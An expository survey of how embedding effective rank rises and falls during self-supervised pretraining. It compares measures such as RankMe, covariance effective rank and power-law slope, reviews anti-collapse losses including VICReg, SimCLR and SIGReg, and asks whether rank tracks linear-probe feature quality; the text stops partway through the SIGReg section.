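# The rise and fall of embedding rank in self-supervised pretraining, and whether rank measures feature quality

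## Self-supervised pretraining, collapse and effective rank

Self-supervised pretraining means training a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task built from the data itself. The network might fill in a hidden part of an image, predict the next word of a text, or match two crops of one photograph. The task is mainly a way to produce a network that turns each input into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) from which later tasks, such as image classification, are easy to solve with few labels.

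Without labels, it is hard to tell whether a model's feature vectors are improving during training. The training loss can be badly misleading, so researchers have looked for a measure based on the vectors themselves. A popular one is the effective rank, a smooth count of the directions that a dataset's vectors use. In some pretraining runs, this count climbs early and then drops, and the best features appear far from the peak. In other runs, it only climbs, or it falls first. Researchers disagree on whether a high count means good features, partly because papers compute it in different ways and on different vectors.

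### Views, encoder and projector

Much of the work on rank grew out of joint-embedding methods, which train a network to give matching vectors to two altered versions of one input. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, an image method whose layout many later methods share. SimCLR makes two views of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. An encoder (here ResNet-50, a standard image network) turns each view into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the representation. A projector, a small network with one hidden layer, then turns the representation into an embedding of 128 numbers. The training loss is computed only on the embedding, and after training, users discard the projector and keep the representation. Other methods make the projector wider than the representation. *VICReg* (Bardes,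 Ponce and LeCun, 2021), for example, used three layers of 8,192 units on top of the same encoder.

Training with a projector helps even though it is later discarded. Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier does more than 10 percentage points better on the representation than on the embedding. They attribute this to the loss, which pushes the embedding to be the same for both views, so the projector can remove whatever differs between them, including colour or orientation that a later task might need. To check this, they included rotation among the alterations in one run, then trained a small network to identify which of four rotations an image had undergone. It was right 67.6% of the time from the representation and 25.6% of the time from the embedding, where guessing gives 25%. Measuring the rank of the representation is therefore rather different from measuring the rank of the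 embedding.

The simplest joint-embedding loss just asks the two views to agree. Write $f_\theta$ for encoder and projector together, and $x_1, x_2$ for two views of one input:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x_1) - f_\theta(x_2)\rVert^2$$

A squared distance cannot be negative, and a network that outputs the same vector $c$ for every input makes all of these distances zero. So a network can solve the agreement task perfectly with outputs that contain no information about the data.

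### Complete and dimensional collapse

Gradient descent does reach this useless solution. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained networks with the loss above on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used a projector with 128 outputs and varied how its output was normalised between runs.

| Normalisation of the embedding | Training loss | Average standard deviation of a coordinate | Average correlation between coordinates | Linear-probe accuracy |
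|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 35.44% |
| Each coordinate scaled to unit variance | 7.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 70.85% |
| Coordinates also decorrelated | 39.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 84.41% |

Without normalisation, the embeddings collapse completely, so every input has the same one. Accuracy is still above the 10% expected from chance because it is measured on the representation rather than the collapsed embedding. Once the embeddings coincide, almost no gradient flows back into the encoder, so it presumably keeps much of what its random initial weights captured.

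Scaling each coordinate to unit variance prevents the embeddings from all collapsing to a single point, but dimensional collapse still occurs. The coordinates have a correlation of 0.99, so all 128 have nearly the same value for a given input, and the embeddings lie close to a line. When the coordinates are decorrelated, the embeddings spread along other directions and accuracy rises by more than 13 points. Hua and colleagues saw a gain of about three points (69.52% to 72.45%) with a two-output projector, where there is only one extra direction to recover.

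The loss gets worse down the table while the features get better, so comparing losses across such runs doesn't show which has the better features. The table also covers only extreme differences in rank. Going from roughly one direction to many helped a great deal, but the table doesn't show whether a network that already uses 90 directions would gain from using 110.

Milder dimensional collapse is common in methods that work well. It occurs in SimCLR even though the loss pushes the embeddings of different images apart, which might be expected to spread them across all the available directions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and found that some of the embedding's 128 directions had practically no variance. *Understanding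 and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), Facebook AI's plain-language account of the same work, gives the number of such directions as about 30.

The projector seems to keep collapse from reaching the representation. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projector, the representation collapsed along some directions, which did not happen when they used one. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, similarly reports that several methods show varying degrees of collapse after the projector and none before it.

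### How different methods avoid the constant solution

Every joint-embedding method needs something besides agreement between views to prevent collapse. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR use the other images in the batch. Their loss is low when the two views of an image are more similar to each other than to views of the others.

Regularised methods add an anti-collapse term that acts on the batch of embeddings as a whole. VICReg penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation drops below a threshold and any covariance between coordinates. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) computes the matrix of correlations between the coordinates of one view's embedding and those of the other's, and pushes it towards the identity to make each coordinate agree with itself across views and be uncorrelated with the rest. Removing either part of the loss lowers ImageNet accuracy, which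 was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with only the agreement part, and 0.1% (chance level for 1,000 classes) with only the decorrelation part.

LeJEPA, a recent member of this family introduced by Balestriero and LeCun (2025), combines a prediction loss between views with a term called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, with equal spread in every direction. They also found that LeJEPA's training loss correlates strongly with feature quality, unlike the loss values in the table above. However, Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, showed that the features stay anisotropic despite SIGReg, and that the prediction loss conflicts with the isotropic target.

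Self-distilling and predictive methods have no explicit loss term that spreads the vectors out. In a typical design, a student network predicts the output of a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's, and no gradient passes through the teacher. DINO trains the student to match the teacher's output across different views of the same image, while I-JEPA predicts the representations of missing parts of an image from the visible part. Bardes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody clearly understood why such teacher-student designs avoid collapse.

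Masked reconstruction, as in the masked autoencoder (MAE), hides patches of an image and trains the network to restore the pixels. A network that gave every image the same vector would fail at this task, because it has to recover the input from its vectors. Next-token prediction, the usual pretraining task of language models, also prevents this constant solution. As Wang (2026) points out in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, the next token (a word or a piece of one) serves as its own label. A model with the same internal vector for every context could only ever make the same prediction. Neither task rules out dimensional collapse, because most of the variation in a model's vectors may still lie in a few directions.

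### Linear probes as the yardstick

"Good features" in this literature nearly always means a good score on a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the encoder, computes representations for a labelled dataset and fits a linear model to predict the labels from them. In the regression form that Balestriero and LeCun analyse, with representations as the rows of $\mathbf{Z}$ and labels $\mathbf{y}$, the probe is

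$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\; \lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{Z}\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly large weights are penalised. For images people usually fit a linear classifier on ImageNet and report how often its top guess is right. With ResNet-50 encoders, SimCLR reaches 69.3%, VICReg and Barlow Twins both reach 73.2%, and a network that trained on the labels from the start reaches 76.5%.

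Because the probe is so simple, a high score means that the representations already contained the information in a form a linear model can use. A low score is harder to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that a linear model can't use. Some researchers therefore classify each input by its nearest neighbours among the representations, or fine-tune the whole network on the new task. The three methods do not always put models in the same order, as Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) note in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, citing earlier work. Fine-tuning also changes the representations being evaluated, so Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) mostly used linear probes when they proposed effective rank as a measure of quality in *RankMe*.

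All of these tests need labels. Rank needs only the vectors.

### Effective rank

The vectors of $N$ inputs, each of length $K$, form the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{Z}$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the data extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values. This number is nearly useless for real data, because rounding error alone can make a singular value that should be zero slightly positive. Counting only the singular values above some small threshold avoids this, but the result then depends on the threshold.

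Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, had a different problem. They worked in signal processing and wanted to adjust parameters until a matrix lost rank, which gradient methods cannot do with a quantity that jumps between whole numbers. Their solution was to turn the singular values into shares of their sum and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \operatorname{erank}(\mathbf{Z}) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

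Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, and the exponential converts it into a count. If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly $m$. If one singular value dominates, the effective rank is close to 1. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and rescaling or rotating the matrix does not change it.

Roy and Vetterli illustrate the difference with a 4×4 matrix whose single parameter $\rho$ sets the correlation between neighbouring coordinates. The ordinary rank is 4 for every $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1. The effective rank is 4 at $\rho = 0$ and falls as the correlation grows. At $\rho = 0.9$, their formula gives about 1.49.

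### One set of vectors, three numbers

The definition applies to any matrix, and papers differ in which one they use. RankMe applies it to the matrix of embeddings $\mathbf{Z}$ as the network produces it. Other papers first compute the covariance matrix of the embedding vectors and apply the formula to that, which gives the covariance effective rank. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, and for vectors with mean zero those are proportional to the squares of the singular values of $\mathbf{Z}$, so the covariance effective rank gives more weight to directions with large singular values.

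Suppose the vectors have mean zero and their four singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1. These sum to 8, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is $1.75 \log 2$, and RankMe is its exponential, $2^{1.75} \approx 3.36$. The covariance effective rank uses the squared values, 16, 4, 1 and 1. The largest direction's share is then 16/22, about 73% instead of 50%, and the same calculation gives an effective rank of about 2.28.

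A third measure, the stable rank, skips entropy and divides the sum of the squares by the largest square:

$$\operatorname{srank}(\mathbf{Z}) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\max_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Here that is 22/16 = 1.375. The same set of vectors therefore counts as using 3.36, 2.28 or 1.375 directions, depending on the measure. Two papers can report "effective rank" for the same network, both citing Roy and Vetterli correctly, and give values of 3.36 and 2.28.

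The measures can also put two models in opposite orders, so no fixed conversion can reconcile them. Suppose model A has one singular value of 4 and eight of 1, and model B has five equal ones. RankMe is about 7.56 for A and 5 for B, while the covariance effective rank is about 3.78 for A and 5 for B. A's long tail of weak directions raises its RankMe, whereas the covariance version mostly reflects the one dominant direction. Over a training run, the same effect could make one curve rise while the other falls.

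Real networks show much larger gaps than these. Wang computed both measures on an unmodified pretrained language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024-dimensional internal vectors. At the last layer, RankMe was 771 and the covariance effective rank was 193. At layer 14 of 28, they were 120 and 1.06, because a single direction carried 99.5% of the variance. Someone who saw only the 1.06 would conclude that this healthy model had undergone almost complete dimensional collapse.

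### Centring, layer, sample size and data

RankMe uses the vectors without subtracting their mean, whereas computing a covariance matrix subtracts it by definition. The mean is the same for all inputs, so it cannot help to tell them apart, but it adds a direction to the uncentred matrix. This can raise or lower RankMe. For example, if a mean in a fifth direction adds a singular value of 8 to the four above, RankMe rises from 3.36 to about 3.67. If it adds a singular value of 40, that value is so much larger than the others that RankMe falls to about 1.92. A mean that drifts during training can therefore change an uncentred rank curve even when the differences between inputs stay the same. Wang found language-model runs in which RankMe fell and its centred variant rose.

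The choice of layer matters at least as much. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe on the embeddings, after the projector, and use it to predict how well the representations will perform. Arputharaj and colleagues compute it on the representations, since public repositories typically offer the encoder without its projector. The two measurements aren't interchangeable, because the projector changes the spectrum. A nonlinear projector can even raise RankMe above the dimension of the representation. Garrido and colleagues trained VICReg with 8,192-dimensional embeddings on top of a 2,048-dimensional representation and got RankMe values above 2,048. They clipped these to 2,048 because the embeddings cannot contain more independent degrees of freedom than the representation they come from.

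The number of samples also limits all of these measures, because a matrix with $N$ rows cannot have a rank above $N$. Garrido and colleagues use 25,600 images, but found that 10,000 already give more than 95% of the final value for 2,048-dimensional embeddings. For text, a sample can be a single token or a whole passage. Wang's 256 test passages supply about 31,000 vectors if each token contributes one, but averaging each passage into a single vector would leave 256 rows and cap the rank at 256 out of a possible 1,024.

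Effective rank depends on the dataset as well as the network. When Garrido and colleagues moved from the pretraining images to other datasets, the entropy-based rank of the embeddings dropped by around half, while the number of singular values above a threshold stayed almost the same. They attribute this to some features occurring less often in the new images, which shrinks the corresponding singular values without removing them.

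### The slope of the spectrum

A different way to summarise a spectrum is to ask how fast it decays. Order the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix from largest to smallest. In many networks they roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

and α-ReQ is the fitted exponent $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ means faster decay and fewer directions in real use; $\alpha = 0$ would mean equal variance in every direction. The scale therefore runs opposite to rank, and its proponents do not want it pushed to an extreme. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022), a forerunner of the measure, reports that accuracy on later tasks is best when $\alpha$ is close to 1. On that view a spectrum can be too flat as well as too steep, while RankMe as a quality score carries no such penalty for flatness.

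To get $\alpha$, one fits a straight line to the eigenvalues plotted on logarithmic axes, and the result depends on which eigenvalues one includes. For the eigenvalues 16, 4, 1 and 1, a line through all four points gives about 2.16, and a line through the first three gives about 2.47. Arputharaj and colleagues fit the same range for every model, from the tenth eigenvalue to 90% of the way down the list. This makes the values comparable across models, but the eigenvalues may still not follow a power law. Garrido and colleagues found that a power law describes uncollapsed representations well but fails on collapsed embeddings, where the spectrum looks more like a plateau followed by a sharp drop.

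Two questions remain once the measure, layer and data are fixed. Why would the number of directions the embeddings use rise and then fall during pretraining, when the loss function and training data don't change? And does that number reflect only the features that later tasks need, or does it also count variation that doesn't help them?

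## Rank curves recorded during joint-embedding training

In some runs of I-JEPA, rank rises early and then falls. The student encoder receives only part of an image, while the teacher receives all of it. A third network, the predictor, takes the student's output and the position of a hidden block and predicts the teacher's vectors for that block. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted vectors and the teacher's, with no anti-collapse term to encourage high rank.

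### The rise and fall in I-JEPA

In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained I-JEPA on ImageNet for 600 epochs, using ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, as the encoder. In one set of runs they varied only the size of the hidden blocks. Each block covered 12.5–20%, 15–20%, 20–25% or 20–30% of the image, depending on the run. During training they computed RankMe from the student's representations of 10,000 images and fitted linear probes to measure ImageNet accuracy.

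RankMe rose early in training and then fell rapidly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of maximal rank. RankMe tracked accuracy poorly in most of these runs, and the exception was the run with the worst features. Accuracy could also fall if training went on too long, even with settings known to work well. LiDAR, the paper's proposed alternative, started low and climbed steadily, which was closer to how accuracy changed.

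Thilak and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay, hidden-block size and size of the visible part one at a time. The checkpoints with the highest RankMe in each set of runs had accuracies between 56.8% and 60.2%, while the most accurate checkpoint in every set reached 70.6%.

The 60.2% and 70.6% checkpoints probably come from a single run. The highest-rank checkpoint in the weight-decay runs has exactly the same scores on ImageNet and five other datasets as the highest-rank checkpoint in the block-size runs, so they are almost certainly the same checkpoint, from the one run that both sets share. By the same reasoning, the 70.6% checkpoint also comes from that run. If so, the run's accuracy was 60.2% when rank peaked and more than 10 points higher at its best checkpoint.

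An early checkpoint would be expected to have worse features because it has had less training. But accuracy could gain another 10 points while rank was below its peak, which is a problem for using rank to measure feature quality. Someone using RankMe to decide when to stop training would have stopped too early.

However, of the four sets of runs, RankMe agreed least with accuracy in the one that varied block size. Thilak and colleagues measured this agreement across checkpoints with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two quantities put all checkpoints in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Kendall's τ was 0.29 when block size varied and 0.68 when the learning rate varied.

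A rank curve that looks badly misleading for one set of vectors may be a fairly good guide to feature quality for another set from the same training runs. The figures above use the student's representations of whole images. Thilak and colleagues also computed RankMe from masked images, using the vectors that enter the loss. Picking the highest-rank checkpoint in the block-size runs then gave a score of 67.9% with the student's vectors, only 2.7 points below the best, but 50.4% with the teacher's.

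### I-JEPA runs that only climb

In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) saw no such fall in rank. They logged RankMe every five epochs in 18 I-JEPA runs of 100 to 150 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The runs used either ViT-Base or a smaller transformer. Some had the standard predictor, and others had ResidualPred, a predictor that starts out close to copying its input. Once a run had left the collapsed state near its start, RankMe never dropped more than 0.3% below its previous high, which is about 0.24 for a run at a RankMe of 80.

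Longer runs on the full ImageNet show the same trend. With the standard predictor, average RankMe over three runs rose from 111 at epoch 30 to 179 at epoch 90. With ResidualPred it rose from 200 to 251. On smaller image sets RankMe also ended far above its starting value, going from about 4 to 37 on CIFAR-10 and from about 7 to 122 on STL-10 over 100 epochs with the standard predictor. (These last figures only compare the two ends of each run, so they don't rule out a higher peak in between.)

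These results may be compatible with those of Thilak and colleagues, because the runs were much shorter. ImageNet-100 has roughly a tenth of ImageNet's images, so 150 epochs on it process about as many images as 15 epochs on the full set, or 2.5% as many as a 600-epoch run. The 90-epoch runs on full ImageNet process only 15% as many.

Accuracy is another hint that the 90-epoch runs stopped at an earlier stage. The standard predictor reached 32.8% on ImageNet in those runs, whereas the highest-rank checkpoint in the shared run of Thilak and colleagues already scored 60.2%. The comparison is rough because the 90-epoch runs used a smaller encoder and images only 128 pixels wide. Still, it seems quite possible that they ended before rank would have peaked. De Melo Costa and colleagues did not test the official I-JEPA recipe at its full resolution and length, so their experiments can't settle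 this.

In these short runs, higher rank accompanied better features. On ImageNet-100, every run with ResidualPred had a higher probe score than every comparable run with the standard predictor, and a higher RankMe from the fifth epoch onward. This comparison doesn't show whether higher rank caused the improvement, because changing the predictor affected more than rank.

### Runs in which rank falls and accuracy suffers

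In another experiment, De Melo Costa and colleagues froze ResidualPred at its initial weights and trained everything else. The representation collapsed by epoch five, when RankMe had fallen from about 25 to between 1.15 and 2.73 in the three frozen runs, compared with 26 to 31 in runs where the predictor could learn. At the end of training, the frozen runs averaged a RankMe of 1.67 and a probe accuracy of 9.9%, compared with 82.1 and 42.7% for runs with a trained predictor.

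A similar split appears on tabular data, where the model predicts representations of hidden columns from visible ones. De Melo Costa and colleagues trained such a transformer on Jannis, a dataset with 54 numerical columns and four classes, in 23 settings that differed in how much of the input was visible and how large the predictor's initial weights were. In 16 settings, RankMe ended below its starting value, typically dropping from about 7 to between 4 and 5. All 16 reached 46.4% accuracy, about what a classifier gets by always guessing the most common class. In the other seven, RankMe rose to between 11 and 28, and accuracy was between 63.9% and 72.9%.

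Whether rank rose or fell therefore perfectly separated useful representations from useless ones. Among the seven successful settings, rank tracked accuracy less closely. The setting with the highest RankMe, 28.3, reached 70.4% accuracy, but the most accurate setting had a RankMe of 25.3.

Text seems especially prone to this kind of failure. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained a text version of I-JEPA on 100,000 English sentences and an image version on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, each for 15 epochs. In the text model, the effective rank of the representations' covariance degenerated, the vectors of different inputs pointed in nearly the same direction, and the features did poorly on downstream tasks. The image model kept a non-degenerate rank. The text result recurred in five runs with different samples of sentences.

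Dinh and Vo attribute the difference to ambiguity. A predictor trained with squared error does best by outputting the average of all the targets that fit the context. If $z_C$ is the context's representation, $p_j$ the position of the hidden piece and $z_T^{(j)}$ its target vector, the best prediction is

$$g^\star(z_C, p_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[z_T^{(j)} \mid z_C, p_j\big]$$

The surroundings of a hidden image patch usually leave little doubt about its content, so this average is close to the real target. But a sentence such as "She poured a glass of ..." could continue with *water*, *wine* or *milk*. The average of their vectors may not correspond to any word, and the error stays large as long as the vectors are far apart. The encoder can reduce the loss by moving the vectors together, which discards the distinction between the words and lowers the rank.

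The order of events fits this explanation, since an estimate of how much the context reveals about the target stopped rising before the rank degenerated. But the timing depends partly on the training schedule. Dinh and Vo raised the learning rate slowly over the first 10 epochs because the text model otherwise collapsed too quickly for them to observe the stages.

### Fine-tuning BERT

Rank can also fall in text models while their features improve. *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied this in SimCSE, a contrastive method for turning sentences into vectors. SimCSE starts from BERT, a pretrained language model. It passes each sentence through the network twice, with some units randomly switched off each time, and treats the two outputs as two views of the sentence.

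Jung and colleagues recorded rank and validation score every five steps. They measured rank as the number of largest singular values needed to account for most of the spectrum's energy, which differs from both RankMe and the covariance effective rank. The validation score measures how well the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors matches human judgements of similarity in meaning, so it also differs from a linear probe.

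Rank rose sharply, peaked and then declined, while the score tended to improve throughout and was best after the rank peak. The correlation between rank and score was 0.85 up to the peak and −0.81 from the peak to the best score. A model could therefore have the same rank at two points in training but a better score at the later one.

The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Rank fell and the score rose over the same steps, and any two quantities with steady trends correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. Jung and colleagues also defined the second phase as ending at the best score, so the −0.81 excludes what rank and score did afterwards.

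BERT's vectors initially lie too close together for cosine similarity to work well. The first phase of training spread them out, and the two views of each sentence agreed less. Once the spread had stabilised, agreement began to recover and rank drifted back from its peak towards its initial value. Classifiers trained to read a sentence's length or parts of its grammatical structure from the vectors did worst near the rank peak and then recovered, while classifiers that identified the words in a sentence improved throughout.

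Fine-tuning may behave differently from pretraining because the model starts with useful features that the new loss can damage and then restore. An encoder that starts from random weights might not show the drop and recovery in agreement seen in BERT.

Accounts of the usual curve in pretraining also conflict. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Information Theory for Self-Supervised Learning*, cite Zhuo and colleagues (2023) for the observation that effective rank consistently increases during self-supervised training. Jung and colleagues cite the same work for a rapid decrease followed by an increase. The two accounts disagree about the start of training, but both have rank rising later. Zhang and colleagues explain the increase by noting that many self-supervised losses push the vectors to spread equally in all directions. This would explain a steady rise, but it doesn't by itself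 predict a drop at the start or end of training.

### Satellite images

In *Far from the Crowd*, Rege Cambrin, Rossi and Varile (2026) trained MoCo v2 from scratch for 50 epochs on satellite images from about 250,000 locations, and embedding rank rose during training. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method that compares each image with a stored queue of earlier ones. One version of the training treated all images equally. The other two gave more weight to easy images at the beginning. Easy images were those that compressed well in one version and those with many other images from within 50 km in the other.

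The effective rank of the encoder's last layer was measured on about 6,000 images from a separate dataset, at epochs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. With equal weights, rank rose slowly and stayed lowest. With weighting by compression, it rose almost continuously and ended highest, and with weighting by location, it plateaued. Five measurements can easily miss a short peak, particularly one before epoch 10.

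Both weighted versions beat the unweighted one on all three later tasks, consistent with their higher rank. But neither was consistently better than the other, even though one ended with a higher rank. Rege Cambrin and colleagues estimated a 70% to 90% probability that the two were practically equivalent, depending on the checkpoint. In this study, rank matched only the large difference in quality between the weighted and unweighted versions.

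They also trained a masked autoencoder, which is not a joint-embedding method. Its rank fluctuated strongly between checkpoints when all images had equal weight, and giving the images different weights mostly removed the fluctuations. A drop between two checkpoints of an equal-weight run could just be instability.

### Which conditions go with a rise and fall

| Training | Data | Vectors and measure | Shape of the curve | Where the score is best |
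|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, 600 epochs (Thilak and colleagues) | ImageNet | Student representations, RankMe | Early rise, rapid fall | Far from the rank peak |
| I-JEPA, 100–150 epochs (De Melo Costa and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | Representations, RankMe | Rise with no drop above 0.3% | In the runs with higher rank |
| I-JEPA, frozen predictor (De Melo Costa and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | Representations, RankMe | Collapse by epoch five | In the runs that did not collapse |
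| Tabular JEPA, 23 settings (De Melo Costa and colleagues) | Jannis | Representations, RankMe | Lower at the end in 16, higher in 7 | In the settings where rank rose |
| Text JEPA, 15 epochs (Dinh and Vo) | C4 sentences | Representations, covariance effective rank | Degenerates | Poor transfer after collapse |
| SimCSE fine-tuning (Jung and colleagues) | Sentences | Sentence vectors, count of large singular values | Sharp rise, then decline | After the rank peak |
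| MoCo v2, 50 epochs (Rege Cambrin and colleagues) | Satellite images | Last encoder layer, effective rank | Climb or plateau | In the two versions with higher rank |

The two clear cases of a rise and fall in rank, I-JEPA and SimCSE, have little in common. I-JEPA trains from scratch for hundreds of epochs to predict hidden image regions, while SimCSE fine-tunes a pretrained language model for at most one epoch. The two cases also use different measures of rank. Their similar curves are therefore weak evidence for a general law of training, and the two falls may well have different causes.

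For I-JEPA, the length of training is the most plausible condition. The lack of an anti-collapse term can't be enough on its own, since rank kept climbing in the shorter runs, which also lacked one. Length is probably not enough for every method either. Thilak and colleagues trained DINO, which does not use masking, for 300 epochs, and its highest-rank checkpoint scored within 0.1 point of the best. They trained data2vec, which predicts a teacher's vectors for masked patches much as I-JEPA does, for 800 epochs, and its highest-rank checkpoint scored 7 to 12 points below the best. This suggests that masked prediction is related to the mismatch between rank and accuracy, but the evidence is limited because they computed DINO's rank on embeddings and that of the other two methods on representations.

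A fall in rank is also ambiguous without an accuracy curve. In the tabular and frozen-predictor runs, training failed and rank ended below its value at random initialisation, whereas in SimCSE rank fell while the model improved. The starting value helps to tell these cases apart, but if rank climbs to 300 and then falls to 200, the model could be discarding either nuisance variation or useful features.

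A direct test for I-JEPA would be to repeat the 600-epoch runs with both the standard predictor and ResidualPred, logging RankMe and probe accuracy every few epochs. If rank fell under both predictors, that would suggest the steady climbs on ImageNet-100 are the early part of a curve that later falls. If rank fell only under the standard predictor, that predictor would be the more likely cause of the decline.

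## How terms against collapse raise rank

Any mechanism that keeps a network from collapsing also spreads out its vectors, so these mechanisms are an obvious possible cause of an early rise in rank. Most of them act only on how widely the vectors spread, regardless of what that spread encodes. Rank can therefore rise because the network has found useful features or because it has amplified nuisance variation that was easy to encode.

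### VICReg's three terms

VICReg is the easiest case to follow because its loss has a separate term for each purpose. For a batch of images with two views each, the rows of $\mathbf{Z}$ are the embeddings of the first views, and the rows of $\mathbf{Z}'$ are the embeddings of the second views. Each embedding has $d$ coordinates. The agreement term $s(\mathbf{Z},\mathbf{Z}')$ is the simple agreement loss from before, which is the squared distance between the embeddings of an image's two views, averaged over the batch.

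The variance term looks at one coordinate $z^j$ at a time and is positive when its standard deviation across the batch is below 1:

$$v(\mathbf{Z}) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation rather than the variance because the gradient of the variance vanishes as embeddings come together, so a variance penalty would stop working as the network neared collapse.

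The covariance term adds up the squared off-diagonal entries of the batch's covariance matrix $C(\mathbf{Z})$:

$$c(\mathbf{Z}) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\neq k} C(\mathbf{Z})_{jk}^2$$

With the weights Bardes and colleagues chose for ImageNet, the whole loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 25\,s(\mathbf{Z},\mathbf{Z}') + 25\,\big[v(\mathbf{Z})+v(\mathbf{Z}')\big] + c(\mathbf{Z})+c(\mathbf{Z}')$$

The variance and covariance terms depend only on the covariance matrix. Both are zero when that matrix is the identity, which also gives the covariance effective rank its highest possible value, $d$. But any $d$ uncorrelated quantities with unit variance have this covariance matrix. If an encoder gave each image its own random Gaussian vector, both terms would be close to zero on a large enough batch, even though the vectors would contain nothing useful about the images. Thilak and colleagues note that even a random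 mapping can have a high effective rank without doing well on later tasks.

The two terms don't strictly require a high effective rank either, because VICReg's variance term sets a minimum spread for every coordinate but no maximum. Suppose ten coordinates are uncorrelated, and one has a standard deviation of 10 while the other nine have a standard deviation of 1. Both terms are zero, but the covariance effective rank is only about 1.6. In practice the agreement term probably prevents such extremes, since stretching a coordinate also stretches any difference between the views.

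These terms act on the embedding, while later tasks use the representation. Bardes and colleagues report that decorrelating the embedding also somewhat decorrelates the representation, an effect they call non-trivial.

### Contrastive repulsion

SimCLR has no separate anti-collapse term, but its loss splits into two similar parts. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of one view, $z'_i$ that of the other view of the same image, $\operatorname{sim}$ the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ a constant called the temperature. The loss for this view is

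$$\ell_i = -\frac{\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z'_i)}{\tau} + \log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\frac{\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k)}{\tau}$$

where the sum runs over every other embedding in the batch. The first part pulls the two views together. The second part pushes $z_i$ away from the other embeddings, and most strongly from those closest to it.

For very large batches, the second part is smallest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the unit sphere, as Zhang and colleagues explain, citing earlier work by Wang and Isola. An even spread has equal variance in every direction. Zhang and colleagues also point out a closed-form link between effective rank and the matrix KL divergence, which measures how far one matrix is from another. Let $M$ be the average of $z_i z_i^\top$ over unit-length embeddings. Their definition of the divergence then gives

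$$\operatorname{erank}(M) = d\,\exp\!\big(-\mathrm{KL}(M\,\Vert\,\tfrac{1}{d}I)\big)$$

So effective rank rises exactly as $M$ approaches a multiple of the identity. Again, nothing in the formula refers to what the directions encode.

*IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) uses a variant of the repulsion. It stores one trainable vector for each training image and pulls the encoder's output towards the vector of its image. Another term pushes the stored vectors apart by penalising the square of every positive cosine similarity between them. The stored vectors start out random, and two random unit vectors with 384 coordinates have a squared cosine of 1/384 on average. Only positive cosines count, so the penalty starts at about half that, 0.0013, where 1 would mean that all vectors coincide. The penalty is therefore almost at its minimum before the encoder has learned anything. Any useful structure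 has to come from the other two terms, which align views with each other and with the stored vectors.

*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) shows that contrastive repulsion does not get stronger as embeddings bunch together. When all similarities are close to 1, each of $K$ other embeddings contributes only about $1/K$ of the repulsive gradient, so the total stays bounded. The repulsion also has no preferred direction, because all the other embeddings are equally close. This might partly explain why SimCLR can leave some directions of its embedding space almost unused.

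### SIGReg

VICReg constrains only variances and correlations, whereas SIGReg compares the whole distribution of embeddings with a standard Gaussian. It does this one line at a time. For a batch of $N$ embeddings $u_i$, it picks $K$ random unit vectors $a_k$, projects the embeddings onto each, and checks whether the resulting numbers look like draws from a standard normal distribution. Up to its weight in the loss, the term for one view, as Das and Chaudhari write it, is

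$$\frac{N}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\int w(t)\,\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{i}t\,a_k^\top u_i} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2dt$$

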